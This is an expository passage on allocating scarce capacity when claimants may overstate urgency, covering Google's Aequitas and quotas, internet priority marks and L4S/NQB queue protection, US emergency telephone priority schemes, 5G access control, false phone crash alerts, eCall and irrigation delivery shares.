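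By 2025 the first phase was essentially complete for traffic to Google's underlying storage layer. In Spanner, a database that Google runs worldwide, about 72% of calls within a cluster used the right class, including those that already did before Aequitas. Some customers were still exempt because they had worked out their own complicated rules with other teams inside Google, and the engineers were trying to bring them into the scheme. Such exceptions may be justified, but if Google grants them to whichever team complains after an overload, the race to the top could start again.

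### Labelling everything critical

The first phase stops developers from choosing a queue directly, but their programs still choose the priority label, which Aequitas does not check. Developers can therefore still overclaim by setting the label too high. Buckley and colleagues mention a user whose performance-critical traffic grew fivefold while engineers were introducing the scheme. They do not explain the growth, which may have been genuine.

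With only the first phase in place, a program that labels everything critical gets everything into the top queue. The second phase makes this less attractive for some programs. Suppose a program has 10 Gb/s of critical traffic and 30 Gb/s of backups, and its share of the top queue during an overload is 20 Gb/s. If it labels its traffic accurately, all 10 Gb/s of critical traffic gets into the top queue. If it labels all 40 Gb/s critical, Aequitas admits a random half, and 5 Gb/s of the critical traffic ends up in the lowest queue, which slows the calls the program most needed to protect.

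A program that only makes backups loses nothing by labelling them critical. If it does this with 40 Gb/s of backups, 20 Gb/s gets into the top class and the other 20 Gb/s goes to the lowest queue, where it belonged. But this can displace other programs' critical traffic. If the top class can take 40 Gb/s in total, a second program with 30 Gb/s of critical traffic gets only 20 Gb/s in, when it would otherwise have got in all 30. A program that labels non-critical calls as critical when they belong in the middle queue may get slower service than if it had labelled them correctly, because rejected calls go to the lowest queue.

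The cap also applies to each pair of machines rather than to each program, so a program that spreads its calls over more machines can get more traffic into the top class, just as a user with two controllers gets two caps under the uniform rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Aequitas doesn't guarantee any application a particular amount of top-class traffic, and that the amount depends on how many other applications share the class.

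*Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (Nair and Kurup, 2026) proposes both a cap and a check on whether traffic behaves as its label implies for AI agents. This approach matters more for marks exchanged between separate networks.

### Quotas and what they leave open

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a central server could give each application a quota, but leave this for future work. Google already had quotas on the network between its data centres. *BwE* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that gives each product group an approved amount of bandwidth between each pair of sites at several priority levels. The amounts depend on the network's capacity and the group's importance to the business, and the sending machines enforce them. Each amount is an entitlement, because a group cannot increase it by labelling more traffic as top priority.

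Quotas can also conflict with correct labelling. Buckley and colleagues warn that if Aequitas moved calls on this network to their correct, higher class, a group might exceed its quota for that class and the quota system would slow its traffic down. The system also downgrades the excess without regard to which calls an application needs most, so the group has to choose which calls to put in the higher class.

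Google's *Handling Overload* describes four levels of criticality for requests, from "sheddable" to "critical plus". Quotas can differ by level, and an overloaded server rejects requests from the lower levels first. Requests from production jobs are "critical", the second-highest level, unless someone changes the setting, so a program's requests can get that priority even if its developer never considered whether they need it.

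Google keeps these levels separate from the network's QoS classes because a request can need a fast answer without being important. Search suggestions, for example, are useful only if they appear almost immediately as someone types, but little harm is done if they never appear. A call can therefore be "performance-critical" even if its failure wouldn't cause great harm. Narang and colleagues draw a related distinction between a flow's urgency, which changes from moment to moment, and its entitlement, which reflects its long-term importance.

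Google's quotas can also add up to more than the capacity. In its example, a service with 10,000 processors gives four named customers quotas totalling 13,000, on the assumption that they will not all reach their limits at once. This is sensible when their peaks are unrelated, but in an emergency that affects everyone, demand may rise together. The service then cannot honour every quota and has to fall back on the criticality labels. Meta's *Network Entitlement Contract based Network Sharing with Agility and SLO Guarantees* instead describes contracts that guarantee a service a set amount of bandwidth for a set period.

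A team with a firm guarantee no longer has to argue for its bandwidth during an overload. But the guarantee also gives the team a reason to overstate its future needs when negotiating the contract, as data centre developers in Texas can when they ask to connect to the grid.

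## Priority marks on internet traffic between networks

Google can correct a wrong label because it owns every program in its data centres. On the internet, packets usually cross several networks with different owners, and none of those owners can make developers at other organisations choose a lower priority class.

Every internet packet has room for a priority mark in its header. *Definition of the Differentiated Services Field (DS Field)* (Nichols, Blake and colleagues, 1998) reserved six bits for it, enough for 64 marks. Each router on the path uses the mark to determine how to handle the packet. Zero means ordinary service, which a router should also give to packets with marks it doesn't recognise.

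The sender can choose any of the 64 values, so the mark shows only the priority the sender claims. IPsec, a common way of encrypting and authenticating packets, does not check the field, so anyone along the path can change a mark without the receiver noticing. A pumping station's alarm and a film download can have the same mark, and a router that uses only the mark cannot give the alarm priority over the download. Nichols and colleagues warn that falsely marked traffic can eventually use up the capacity meant for traffic that needs it.

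### Trust boundaries and policing

Operators deal with this by checking marks where traffic enters their network. *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998) describes a design in which routers at this trust boundary keep, rewrite or erase each mark, and routers further inside can then rely on the result.

Blake and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its chief executive's packets to have priority. Either the executive's computer or the first router the packets reach can mark them. An operator can also identify a customer by the cable its traffic arrives on, if it knows that only one customer is connected to the other end. A network may reset the marks to zero on traffic from another network with which it has no agreement about priority.

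An agreement usually also needs a limit on priority traffic, which the operator enforces by policing. One method is a token bucket. Tokens flow into the bucket at a fixed rate until it is full, and each marked packet uses tokens in proportion to its size. Suppose a water company may send 2 megabits per second (Mb/s) of priority traffic and has a bucket of 50,000 bytes. If it starts sending 10 Mb/s, a full bucket covers the excess for 50 milliseconds. After that, only a fifth of its marked traffic gets priority. The operator can discard the rest, delay it or move it to a lower class.

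Policing turns the mark into an entitlement, much like Google's quotas between its data centres. But the entitlement depends on the agreements between networks along the path. If the company's packets cross four networks and one erases the marks, the packets get ordinary service from there on.

Livingood (2026), in *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations*, based on experience at the US cable company Comcast, reports that most networks replace most or all of these marks when traffic enters. This protects an operator from outsiders' false claims to priority, but it also discards valid claims.

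### A short queue with no extra capacity

Another approach is to offer a class that senders wouldn't want to use for traffic it isn't meant for. *A Non-Queue-Building Per-Hop Behavior (NQB PHB) for Differentiated Services*, by White, Fossati and Geib, defines such a class for traffic too light and steady to cause queues.

Large downloads cause most of the queueing on home connections. A download typically speeds up until it exceeds the capacity of the link, and the excess packets wait in a buffer, which often holds 100 ms of traffic or more. A voice call or a message from a sensor adds almost nothing to this queue but has to wait in it. The non-queue-building (NQB) class gives such traffic a queue of its own, which a sender selects with mark number 45. The argument that senders will use the mark truthfully has four steps:

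1. The marked queue has no priority over the ordinary queue and no capacity reserved for it alone. If either queue is empty, the other can use the whole link.
2. The marked queue is short. White and colleagues recommend room for at most 10 ms of traffic.
3. A voice call sends small, evenly spaced packets that fit easily into a short queue, so it gains from the mark by avoiding the downloads.
4. A download sent to the short queue soon overfills it. The router then discards the excess or moves it to the ordinary queue, where it may arrive out of order. The download gets lower delay, which it hardly needs, and may lose speed.

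For example, a download might have a 50 Mb/s link to itself and a 50 ms round trip to the server. Suppose it uses Reno, an older congestion-control method that halves the data in transit after a loss and then adds one packet per round trip. With a 100 ms buffer, enough packets are waiting to keep the link busy after each cut. With a 10 ms buffer, the download drops to 30 Mb/s after each loss, takes about four seconds to fill the link again, and averages about 44 Mb/s. Cubic, the most common method today, makes smaller cuts and would lose less speed.

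The mark also has a definition that a router can test. A flow, meaning the packets that one program sends to another in one connection, should use no more than about 1% of a typical link's capacity. In any period $T$, it may send at most

$$R\,T + M$$

bytes, where $R$ is the maximum rate and $M$ is the size of the largest packet. On a typical 50 Mb/s link, $R$ is 500 kilobits per second, or 62,500 bytes per second. If $M$ is 1,500 bytes, the flow can send 2,750 bytes in 20 ms. The sender is making a claim about how it will behave, which the operator can measure, rather than about how important its traffic is.

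The first step of the argument has a gap, though, because a download on a busy link can gain much more capacity from the wrong mark than it loses to the short buffer. If ten downloads share a 50 Mb/s link equally, each gets 5 Mb/s. If one uses mark 45 and the router divides capacity equally between the two queues, that download can get up to 25 Mb/s, while the other nine share the remaining 25. White and colleagues acknowledge that a wrongly marked flow may get more than its fair share if the marked queue's weight is higher than it needs to be. They suggest 50% as a reasonable upper limit for that weight and recommend that routers also check how flows behave. The short queue removes much of the motive to use the wrong mark, but busy links also need that check.

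### Fast traffic that promises to slow down

Video calls and cloud games need low delay but use far more than 1% of a link. They can use L4S (low latency, low loss and scalable throughput). The sender sets the two bits next to the six-bit field to show that it will slow down promptly when a router signals congestion. Livingood describes this as a promise to the network rather than a request for special treatment.

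An L4S sender has to make small adjustments often. On a connection with a 50 ms round trip, L4S congestion signals arrive about every 12.5 ms at any speed. A Reno sender at 100 Mb/s goes 28.5 seconds between signals, and a queue may form in that time. L4S traffic shares the customer's existing capacity with ordinary traffic, so Livingood argues that using the mark does not raise the customer's limit.

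The NQB class became a proposed internet standard in May 2026 (RFC Editor, 2026), while the L4S specifications are experimental. By January 2026, Comcast had deployed the low-delay queue, which serves both NQB and L4S traffic, to more than ten million homes. *Dual Queue Low Latency Networking Update* (Nafshi, March 2026) puts the number of devices at about 360 million and lists cloud gaming as the largest use.

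Livingood gives Comcast's own figures for 99th-percentile delay on busy connections. For downloads, better management of the ordinary queue cut this delay from about 65 ms to 33 ms, and the low-delay queue cut it further to about 18 ms. An idle connection already has a delay of 13 to 17 ms, so there is little left to remove. About two thirds of the improvement came from better management of the ordinary queue, which didn't need any marks. An operator that wants to help urgent messages may therefore do well to shorten everyone's queue first.

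Other operators may take longer. Analysys Mason's *L4S and fixed network slicing could boost operators’ QoE* forecasts that full deployment will probably continue into 2027 and beyond, because it depends on devices and applications as well as networks.

### Scoring each flow by the queue it causes

Cable networks can check behaviour with an algorithm that Briscoe and White (2026), in *The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency*, explain. It runs at the entrance to the low-delay queue and keeps a score for each flow. When a packet arrives, the algorithm measures the current delay $d$ in the queue and converts it into a congestion level $p$. With the default settings on a fast link, $p$ is 0 when the delay is below about 0.5 ms, rises steadily after that, and reaches 1 at 1 ms. The algorithm then updates the flow's score $S$:

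$$S \leftarrow \max(S-\Delta t,\;0) + \frac{p\,L}{A}.$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time since the flow's previous packet, $L$ is the packet's size, and $A$ is about 500 bytes per millisecond, or 4 Mb/s. The score is in milliseconds and falls by one every millisecond, so the algorithm gradually forgives past queueing. It moves the packet to the ordinary queue if the delay is above 1 ms and

$$d \times S > 4,$$

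with both measured in milliseconds. It also moves the packet if the score reaches five seconds.

Suppose the low-delay queue on a 100 Mb/s link has a delay of 1.2 ms, so $p$ is 1. A game sends 200 bytes every 10 ms. A wrongly marked backup sends 1,500 bytes every 0.3 ms, which is 40 Mb/s. Both start with a score of zero.

| Packet | Score before | Added | New score | Delay × score | Goes to |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
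| Game | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.48 | Low-delay queue |
| Backup, first packet | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.60 | Low-delay queue |
| Backup, second packet | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 6.84 | Ordinary queue |

The game's score returns to zero long before its next packet. The backup's score keeps rising while the delay lasts, so its later packets also go to the ordinary queue. If traffic on the link had been light enough that no queue formed, $p$ would have been 0 and the backup's score would have stayed at zero, even at the same speed.

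Briscoe and White want to penalise queueing rather than speed. In one of their examples, a steady flow uses 80% of a link and another flow sends bursts at 45%. During each burst the total is 125%, and the two flows' scores grow in proportion to their rates, so 64% of the responsibility is assigned to the steady flow and 36% to the bursts. Between bursts, neither score grows. A slower steady flow would also have prevented the queue, so it is assigned part of the responsibility even though it did nothing new when the burst arrived. The algorithm has no information about which flow matters more.

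Moving a packet to the ordinary queue delays it and may put it out of order. This mild harm is deliberate, because without it every sender could mark all its packets and rely on the algorithm to sort them into the right queue. The low-delay queue would then exceed its limit more often, and the equipment would need more memory for scores.

The algorithm treats wrongly marked traffic the same way whether the error was accidental or deliberate, so the operator doesn't have to prove intent, which FERC must do in a fraud case. At Google, developers whose calls were slow asked for a higher class, but a controller that marks its backups as low-delay may find that they get slower and return them to the ordinary queue.

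Livingood reports a debate about whether this protection is necessary. Some engineers expect developers to notice and correct wrong marks because their own users would suffer. Livingood still considers the protection prudent, since malicious software could flood the queue.

### Where the design can fail

A low-delay mark only works if it reaches the congested link. Livingood says that networks rarely erase the L4S bits, but that many would have to change their router settings to let mark 45 through. They may hesitate, because much existing Wi-Fi equipment prioritizes this mark over ordinary traffic, which again gives senders a reason to mislabel their traffic. White and colleagues reply that such equipment gives priority to 32 of the 64 marks. A cheating sender would do better with one of the other 31, which don't carry the risk of being put in a short queue elsewhere.

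For traffic going to a network that may contain such equipment, White and colleagues recommend either erasing the mark or guarding against its misuse, for example by limiting marked traffic to 5% of the capacity of the connection between the two networks. On a 10 Gb/s connection, the limit would be 500 Mb/s, so marked traffic could fill at most half of a 1 Gb/s link inside the next network.

The scoring can also penalise traffic that did little to cause the queue. At a delay of 2 ms, the limit is a score of 2. A single 1,500-byte packet adds 3, so the algorithm would move even the first full-sized packet of a new flow. A virtual private network (VPN), which bundles many connections into one encrypted flow, can build up a score faster than a single program would. Briscoe and White reduce this risk by having the algorithm act only when there is a real delay.

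The algorithm also has limited memory, with 32 individual records by default and one shared record for flows that can't find a free one. About 94 hostile flows, sending more than 400 Mb/s in total, would give a new flow a 99% chance of having to use the shared record. The algorithm would then often send the new flow's packets to the ordinary queue because of other senders' behaviour.

A sender can also exploit the separate records by splitting its traffic. Suppose the backup divides its 40 Mb/s among 20 flows of 2 Mb/s, and every flow gets its own record. Each flow sends a 1,500-byte packet every 6 ms. Each packet adds 3 to its flow's score, which returns to zero before the next one arrives. At a delay of 1.2 ms, the algorithm lets all 20 flows stay, although together they cause as much queueing as the undivided backup did. With 500-byte packets, they could stay until the delay exceeded 4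 ms.

Scoring by flow has the same weakness as capping each claimant without checking who is behind it. Briscoe and White admit that it is a practical choice with "no scientific basis". White and colleagues recommend also limiting each customer's total traffic across both queues, so that a sender who splits its traffic mainly harms others on the same connection.

### Emergencies that need more capacity

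The low-delay queue suits small emergency messages that have to arrive quickly, such as a command to close a valve. It helps much less when a user needs to send a lot of data.

Suppose a flood control centre needs 20 Mb/s for live video of a damaged dam, and its 50 Mb/s link is also carrying nine downloads. The video is 40 times too fast for the NQB class. With L4S, it could have low delay, but it would have to send data more slowly as the link filled. If the ten flows shared the link equally, the video would get 5 Mb/s, so the picture would be poorer but arrive without much delay. To get the other 15 Mb/s, the centre would need an entitlement or some proof of its role that the operator accepts, such as the authorisation that emergency workers have on telephone networks.

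Even small messages can fill a damaged link. If its capacity falls from 50 to 2 Mb/s, four flows that each send the permitted 0.5 Mb/s would use all of it. White and colleagues leave it to each application to detect this and react. If all four flows are essential, someone still has to decide which should send less.

The design works because calls and downloads need different things from the network. An electricity operator could similarly let customers choose between a small supply soon after an outage and a full supply later. A home that mainly needs light and a phone charger might choose the small supply, while a factory would probably wait. But a hospital and a foundry that both need 5 MW immediately would choose the same option, so the operator would still not know which need was more critical.

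## Emergency priority on telephone and mobile networks

Emergency workers in the US can use a credential to prove their role to a phone network, which then puts their calls ahead of others when lines are full. The government confirms in advance that they do essential work. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) covers landlines, and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) covers mobile phones. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs both.

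According to CISA's *Priority Telecommunications Services (PTS)* (2024), a GETS user dials an access number, enters a PIN and then dials the number they want. On an enrolled mobile phone, a WPS user dials star, 272 and then the number. If every radio channel is busy, the network moves the WPS call ahead of ordinary calls waiting for a free one. The priority also works between the major carriers, whereas most internet networks replace packet marks at their borders.

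The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates WPS. The FCC's *Review of Rules and Requirements For Priority Services* (2022) divides users into five levels:

| Level | Group | Examples |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Executive leadership and policy makers | The president, governors, mayors |
| 2 | Disaster response and military command | Emergency managers, National Guard leaders |
| 3 | Public health, safety and law enforcement | Police, fire crews, hospital staff |
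| 4 | Public services, utilities and public welfare | Power, water and sewage staff |
| 5 | Disaster recovery | Managers of later recovery work |

Level 1 also includes a few technicians who are essential to restoring mobile networks. According to CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)*, every WPS call has priority over ordinary calls, and carriers use the levels only in extreme congestion.

### Who vouches for the user

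Each organisation names a contact person, who decides which staff need the service and requests it for them. For WPS, the FCC's rules also require a state or federal agency to authenticate and evaluate the request. DHS then approves or rejects it, and a carrier may provide the service only with DHS's authorisation.

The contact person knows the staff but also works for the organisation that benefits. CISA's *User Organization Responsibilities for the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service* sets no limit on how many cards or WPS subscriptions an organisation can request, as long as each user is eligible. InfraGard, a membership organisation for people who protect critical infrastructure, offers WPS to all its members.

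A 2019 fact sheet posted by Kansas 911 (2020) lists just over 155,000 WPS users. By 2022 the FCC counted more than 606,000, along with 330,600 GETS cards. Much of this growth may have been justified, since many essential workers had probably never enrolled, but every new user makes the credential slightly less useful to the others. Suppose a mobile mast can start 20 calls a minute and 200 people are trying to call. If 10 of them have WPS, all 10 get through in the first minute, but if 40 have it, 20 of them have to wait.

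### What the credential leaves unchecked

The PIN or the enrolled phone verifies who is calling, but not that the call is urgent. A hospital manager could use WPS during a flood to find a surgeon or to discuss next year's budget, and the network would treat both calls alike. Callers still declare the urgency themselves by dialing the code, although someone has checked their role.

CISA distinguishes fraud, which is use of GETS by someone without authorisation, from abuse, which is a cardholder's use of it for personal or non-official calls. CISA monitors all GETS calls as they happen and may ask the contact person whether unusual activity is legitimate. The contact person must review a monthly record of every call, including the number called and the length, and check the list of users once a year. The call records can expose a stolen PIN or a long call to a cardholder's family, but a routine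 call between two government offices looks the same in them as an urgent one.

Until 2022, WPS users had to dial the code for every call. The FCC dropped that requirement because the extra step could slow an emergency response, and left carriers and DHS to agree on how users invoke priority. The change makes practical sense, since CISA names misdialling as a significant cause of failed priority calls in major emergencies. But where priority is always on, users no longer have to consider whether a particular call needs it.

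CISA reports that 95% of Wireless Priority Service calls get through, up from more than 93% in the 2019 fact sheet. A single rate for all emergencies doesn't show how the service performed in the worst hour of a particular hurricane, or how many of the calls would have succeeded without priority. In 2022 DHS wanted the FCC to require carriers to report usage and performance. Carriers objected that the rule would duplicate existing reports and limit their flexibility, and the FCC declined to adopt it.

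The FCC's rules also allow pre-emption, which means ending a less important call to make room for a more important one. WPS users at any level may displace calls in progress, except calls to 911, the US emergency number. The rules do not require pre-emption, and CISA says WPS calls do not pre-empt calls in progress. Carriers must keep a reasonable amount of radio spectrum available to the public.

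### Priority that expires

A third programme, Telecommunications Service Priority, decides which circuits phone companies install and repair first. It covers about 365,000 circuits at places such as hospitals and military bases. Its categories approximate criticality because they depend on how soon an interruption would do serious harm. The highest category is for national security services that cannot lose their connection for even a few minutes. In the other categories, serious harm might begin anywhere from a few minutes to a day after an interruption.

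These priorities last three years unless the user justifies them again. The special level for new circuits in an emergency lasts only 30 days unless DHS extends it. A phone company that doubts a request should ask the government to verify it, but must not delay an emergency request in the meantime. Within 90 days of getting the circuit, the user must report which event it was for. Acting on requests before checking them suits a disaster, when a slow check could lead to deaths, but the reports discourage false claims only if someone reads and acts on them.

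### FirstNet

WPS gives its users priority on ordinary mobile networks. FirstNet is a separate service for police, fire and ambulance crews, which Congress created in 2012 because of communications failures during the attacks of September 11, 2001. AT&T runs it under a 25-year contract, and a federal body, the FirstNet Authority, oversees the work. FirstNet has its own radio spectrum, Band 14, which ordinary AT&T customers can also use, but AT&T removes them when the band is congested (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Oversight Challenges Due to Shared NPSBN Network Architecture*, 2026).

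The FirstNet Authority's *Into the Storm* (2026) reports about 30,600 agencies and organisations and more than 7.8 million connected devices in the year to September 2025. The Authority counted 8.2 million devices by the end of April 2026. First responders' priority is always on, so a police tablet may keep its priority while downloading a routine update, even when it competes for capacity with a call from a burning building.

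Hospitals, utilities and debris-clearing companies can also join as "extended primary" users, who can receive priority when a public safety agency "uplifts" them. A water company's subscription therefore establishes its role in advance, and during a flood an emergency manager who knows the local situation can decide that it needs capacity now. That decision can be slow, because the manager may be dealing with hundreds of other problems when the water company calls.

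The FirstNet Authority reports that during Hurricane Helene in 2024, AT&T's response team received 217 requests for emergency support, and 66 agencies got portable equipment such as mobile masts. Hurricane Milton brought 48 requests two weeks later. After the Texas floods of July 2025, the team received 24 requests and sent 36 pieces of equipment. These numbers measure demand for equipment, not how well priority worked on congested masts. They suggest that broken networks were a large part of the problem, and priority does not help users connect through a mast that is out of service.

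Independent reviews have been less favourable. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FirstNet Authority’s Oversight of Service Availability* (2026) found that the authority had not ensured that the network met its availability requirements. In August 2026 the inspector general added that AT&T had not agreed to let its staff test the network's security independently. Security also matters for priority, because a credential is less useful if an attacker can get into the system that checks it. The law behind the authority expires on 22 February 2027. *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, November 2026) reported that its renewal was caught up in a dispute over control.

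WPS and FirstNet priorities can also conflict when both services are in use on the same masts. FirstNet asked the FCC not to let other priority services override its own. T-Mobile wanted all WPS users to have the same priority on every network, including FirstNet. The FCC decided that its WPS rules do not govern priority within FirstNet, but do apply when a FirstNet customer uses WPS.

### How a phone asks a full network for access

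All these credentials have to work through the procedure that any phone or machine follows to connect. 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, calls the 5G version unified access control, and it has five main steps.

1. The network broadcasts limits for different kinds of request. 3GPP lets it set them by access identity, which describes the user, and by access category, which describes the purpose.
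2. The device classifies its own request. Most phones have identity 0, which carries no privileges. Identity 1 is for priority services such as WPS, 13 is for public utilities and 14 is for emergency services. Category 2 means an emergency call, while other categories cover voice, text messages and data. 3GPP makes the device responsible for choosing the identities and the category.
3. The device checks whether the limits bar its request. An exempt identity passes immediately. Otherwise the device draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes ahead only if it is below the broadcast probability. If not, it waits before trying again.
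4. A device that passes sends a short connection request with an establishment cause, such as "emergency", "high-priority access" or "voice call". Under 3GPP's *23.501v20.2.0*, the base station gives the connection priority if the device has indicated priority.
5. The base station accepts or rejects the request. Once the device is connected, the core network, which manages subscriptions, can authenticate its SIM card and look up what the customer is entitled to.

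The third step depends on the device's honesty. Let $p$ be the broadcast probability and $T$ the average wait after a failed draw. A device that keeps trying will wait on average

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,T.$$

If $p$ is 0.1 and $T$ is 16 seconds, the average wait is 144 seconds. A device that skips the draw does not wait, and the network cannot distinguish its request from one sent by a device that passed the draw.

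Devices that skip the draw leave less capacity for the others. If 1,000 devices want to connect at once and $p$ is 0.1, about 100 requests reach the base station. If 100 of the 1,000 skip the draw, they alone produce 100 requests, and the network would have to bar the other 900 completely to keep the total at 100.

A false establishment cause can help a device past the next obstacle, because an overloaded base station may reject ordinary requests and accept urgent ones. The base station has to respond before it can check the subscription. What the device gains after that depends on which cause it misstated:

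- If it states "emergency", it gets a session for reaching the emergency services, which is of no use for uploading a backup.
- If it states "high-priority access", the core network can see that the subscription does not include it. The network may then refuse the priority, although the device may already have got a connection sooner than it should have.
- If it states "voice call" and sends data, the subscription does not settle the matter, since almost every customer may do both. The network can only compare the claim with the traffic that follows.

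The table separates what the device supplies from what the network can check.

| Part of the procedure | Source | What the network can check |
|---|---|---|
| Access identity | SIM card or network settings, applied by the device | The subscription, after connection |
| Access category | Device | Whether later traffic fits the purpose |
| Random draw | Device | Almost nothing in a single case |
| Establishment cause | Device | The subscription or later traffic, depending on the cause |
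| Right to displace others | Core network | The device cannot set it |

An ordinary app cannot easily misstate these things, because the modem's software classifies each request. Manufacturers test their devices against the standard. For example, 3GPP's *11.3.2 UAC / Access Identity 0 / 0% access probability* covers a device with no special identity when $p$ is zero, including its emergency calls. Because the software follows fixed rules, testing it once can replace checking every claim. Such a test gives less assurance about a controller that can choose what to report to its modem. If a pumping station's controller opens an emergency call for a routine fault, the modem will follow its rules correctly and classify the request as an emergency.

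The standard also has a category for requests that can wait, which suits devices such as electricity meters. An operator can configure a meter to use this category, so the meter doesn't have to determine its own priority. If the meter makes an emergency call, it still gets the emergency category, because that rule comes earlier in 3GPP's list and the first matching rule applies.

### Whose connection the network drops

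A device that connects to the network may still not get or keep the capacity it needs. When a mast is full, 5G networks use a setting called allocation and retention priority to decide which connections to admit and which to drop. It consists of a level from 1 (most important) to 15 and two yes-or-no values that determine whether a connection may displace others and whether others may displace it.

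Suppose a mast at full capacity is carrying a film stream at level 12, which other connections may displace, and a phone call at level 9, which they may not. A water company's connection then arrives at level 5 with the right to displace others. The network can drop the film stream to make room. If the mast were carrying only phone calls that could not be displaced, the network could not drop any of them, even though the water company's connection has higher priority.

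The core network sets these values from the subscription and the operator's policy, so a device cannot improve them by misstating its establishment cause. Like the credentials, they reflect an earlier decision. The operator can assign different values to different services, such as a higher level for the water company's alarms than for its office traffic. The operator must still trust the company to send only alarms through the alarm service, or check what it sends.

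### Phones that report crashes

Anyone can call 911 without a credential. Call centres accept every caller's claim at first and then try to verify it. This system came under strain when machines began to make calls.

In September 2022 Apple released the iPhone 14, which calls emergency services if its sensors detect what looks like a severe car crash. Some Apple Watches have the same feature. The owner first gets an alert and, according to Android Authority, has 10 seconds to cancel the call. *WCPO* (2022) reported that a call centre in Warren County, Ohio, received 12 calls from phones on one amusement park's roller coaster between 18 September and 9 October.

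Skiing caused far more false calls. The 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash alerts in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to the Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Entrepreneur reported that the centre received 185 false calls in one week in mid-January, twice its usual weekly total for all calls. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reported that the sheriff in Cook County, Minnesota, had counted 155 false calls since the start of December.

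Summit County's call-takers followed up every alert by calling the phone back. If the owner didn't answer, as often happened, the ski patrol went to the location. If each alert took one call-taker ten minutes, January's 524 alerts would have taken about 87 hours, not counting the ski patrol's time. Trina Dummer, the centre's interim director, told KUNC (2023) that this was "diverting essential resources away from people who need it".

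Apple said the iPhone's crash detection had already helped to save several lives. In nearby Pitkin County, none of the 15 to 20 automatic calls a day had been a real emergency on the slopes. But iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* also described two phones in the area that correctly reported the same car crash. So a call centre cannot ignore these alerts, even if nearly all of them are false, without eventually leaving someone in a wrecked car.

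Apple's software unintentionally sent false crash alerts for skiers because hard falls resemble crashes, and because Apple set the alert threshold but did not pay for the call centres' time. An alert's reliability also depends on where the phone is. Suppose the sensor mistakes one hard fall in a hundred for a crash. It would produce 20 false alerts a day at a resort with 2,000 hard falls a day, but on a road where hard falls are rare, most of its alerts could be real.

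### Countdowns, thresholds and calls back

The countdown works well for someone holding the phone, but someone wearing a thick jacket may not feel or hear it. Ski resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their software or turn the feature off. Turning it off stops the false calls but also leaves the skier without its protection on the drive home.

MacRumors (2023) reported that Apple changed its detection software in November 2022 and sent four employees to watch the Summit County centre work for a day. Summit County's alerts kept rising after the update, but this does not prove that the update failed, because the ski season was getting busier and more people were buying the phone. A stricter threshold may miss a real crash that looks like a fall.

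Calling back is the most general way to filter out false alerts, because it can work whatever caused them. But an unconscious driver won't answer, and neither will a skier who hasn't heard the phone. When no one answers, the dispatcher needs other evidence, such as whether the phone is on a road or moving back towards the ski lift.

Android phones have a related problem with a shortcut that can call emergency services after five presses of the power button. In June 2023, British police chiefs partly blamed it for record numbers of emergency calls. The shortcut treats the presses as deliberate, though the phone may have been in a pocket, and does not assess whether there is an emergency.

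### Cars that call 112

Europe's eCall system calls the emergency number 112 from a car when the airbags inflate or someone presses an SOS button. It sends data such as the car's location and opens a voice connection. Newly approved models of cars and vans have had to include it since 2018.

The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports on at least 350,000 calls in the UK since then. In 2024, people made more than 85% of the calls by pressing the button, and about three quarters of those were false alarms, compared with about a third of the automatic calls. The airbag trigger was much more reliable, but out of every 100 calls, roughly 21 were real emergencies reported with the button and 10 were real ones reported automatically. A driver can also need help without a crash, for example during a heart attack.

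The causes of the false button calls included misuse, poorly designed controls, system faults and salespeople demonstrating the button, according to Highways News' *eCall praised for “untapped potential” amid concerns about false alarms*. Unlike a stricter threshold, a better button would prevent some of these calls without making the system miss any crashes.

Elsewhere the numbers are less clear. *10 years of eCall in the EU*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), reports 658,000 eCalls, up 56%, but says exact figures for false calls are hard to find. Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025) cites reports from control centres in Bavaria that more than 90% of automatic emergency calls are false. That figure covers other devices as well as cars, so it does not contradict the British one.

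Some carmakers route the calls through their own call centres, which pass on those that seem real. Real calls may take a little longer to reach an ambulance service, but the company that designed the car then pays for its false alarms and has a reason to reduce them. An eCall's data also show whether the car or a person started the call. An operator could have infrastructure controllers send the same information, so that a flood alarm from a water-level sensor is labelled differently from one raised by an employee or an AI agent. The operator could then record how often each kind of alarm was true and use those records to decide which alarms to check first.

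## Irrigation channels and storm sewers

Each property on the irrigation channels of northern Victoria, Australia, holds a fixed share of its channel's capacity. When farmers order more water than the channel can carry, the operator, Goulburn-Murray Water, divides deliveries according to those shares, so farmers can't get extra water by saying their need is urgent.

In March 2025, Goulburn-Murray Water rationed irrigation deliveries for the first time in more than 15 years. Water was plentiful after two very wet years, but a dry spring and autumn pushed orders in the Boort, Dingee and Calivil districts beyond what the channels could deliver (Goulburn-Murray Water, 2025). The rationing affected about 380 customers and lasted almost two months.

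Goulburn-Murray Water's *Understanding your water entitlements* explains that a farmer there needs two separate rights. A water share is a right to part of the water in the dams. A delivery share is a right to part of the channel's capacity, measured in megalitres (ML, or millions of litres) per day. A farmer with plenty of water in the dam can still lack the channel capacity to get it to the crop.

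Under Goulburn-Murray Water's *Terms for Delivery of Water (Conditions Determination)* (2015), farmers on open channels normally order water 48 hours ahead, except those with the smallest outlets. Murray Irrigation's *Water Delivery* describes a similar network in neighbouring New South Wales, where gates called regulators hold each stretch of channel at a target depth and water runs by gravity through outlets that control the flow onto each farm. The regulators and outlets are automated, but a gate cannot pass more water than its channel holds.

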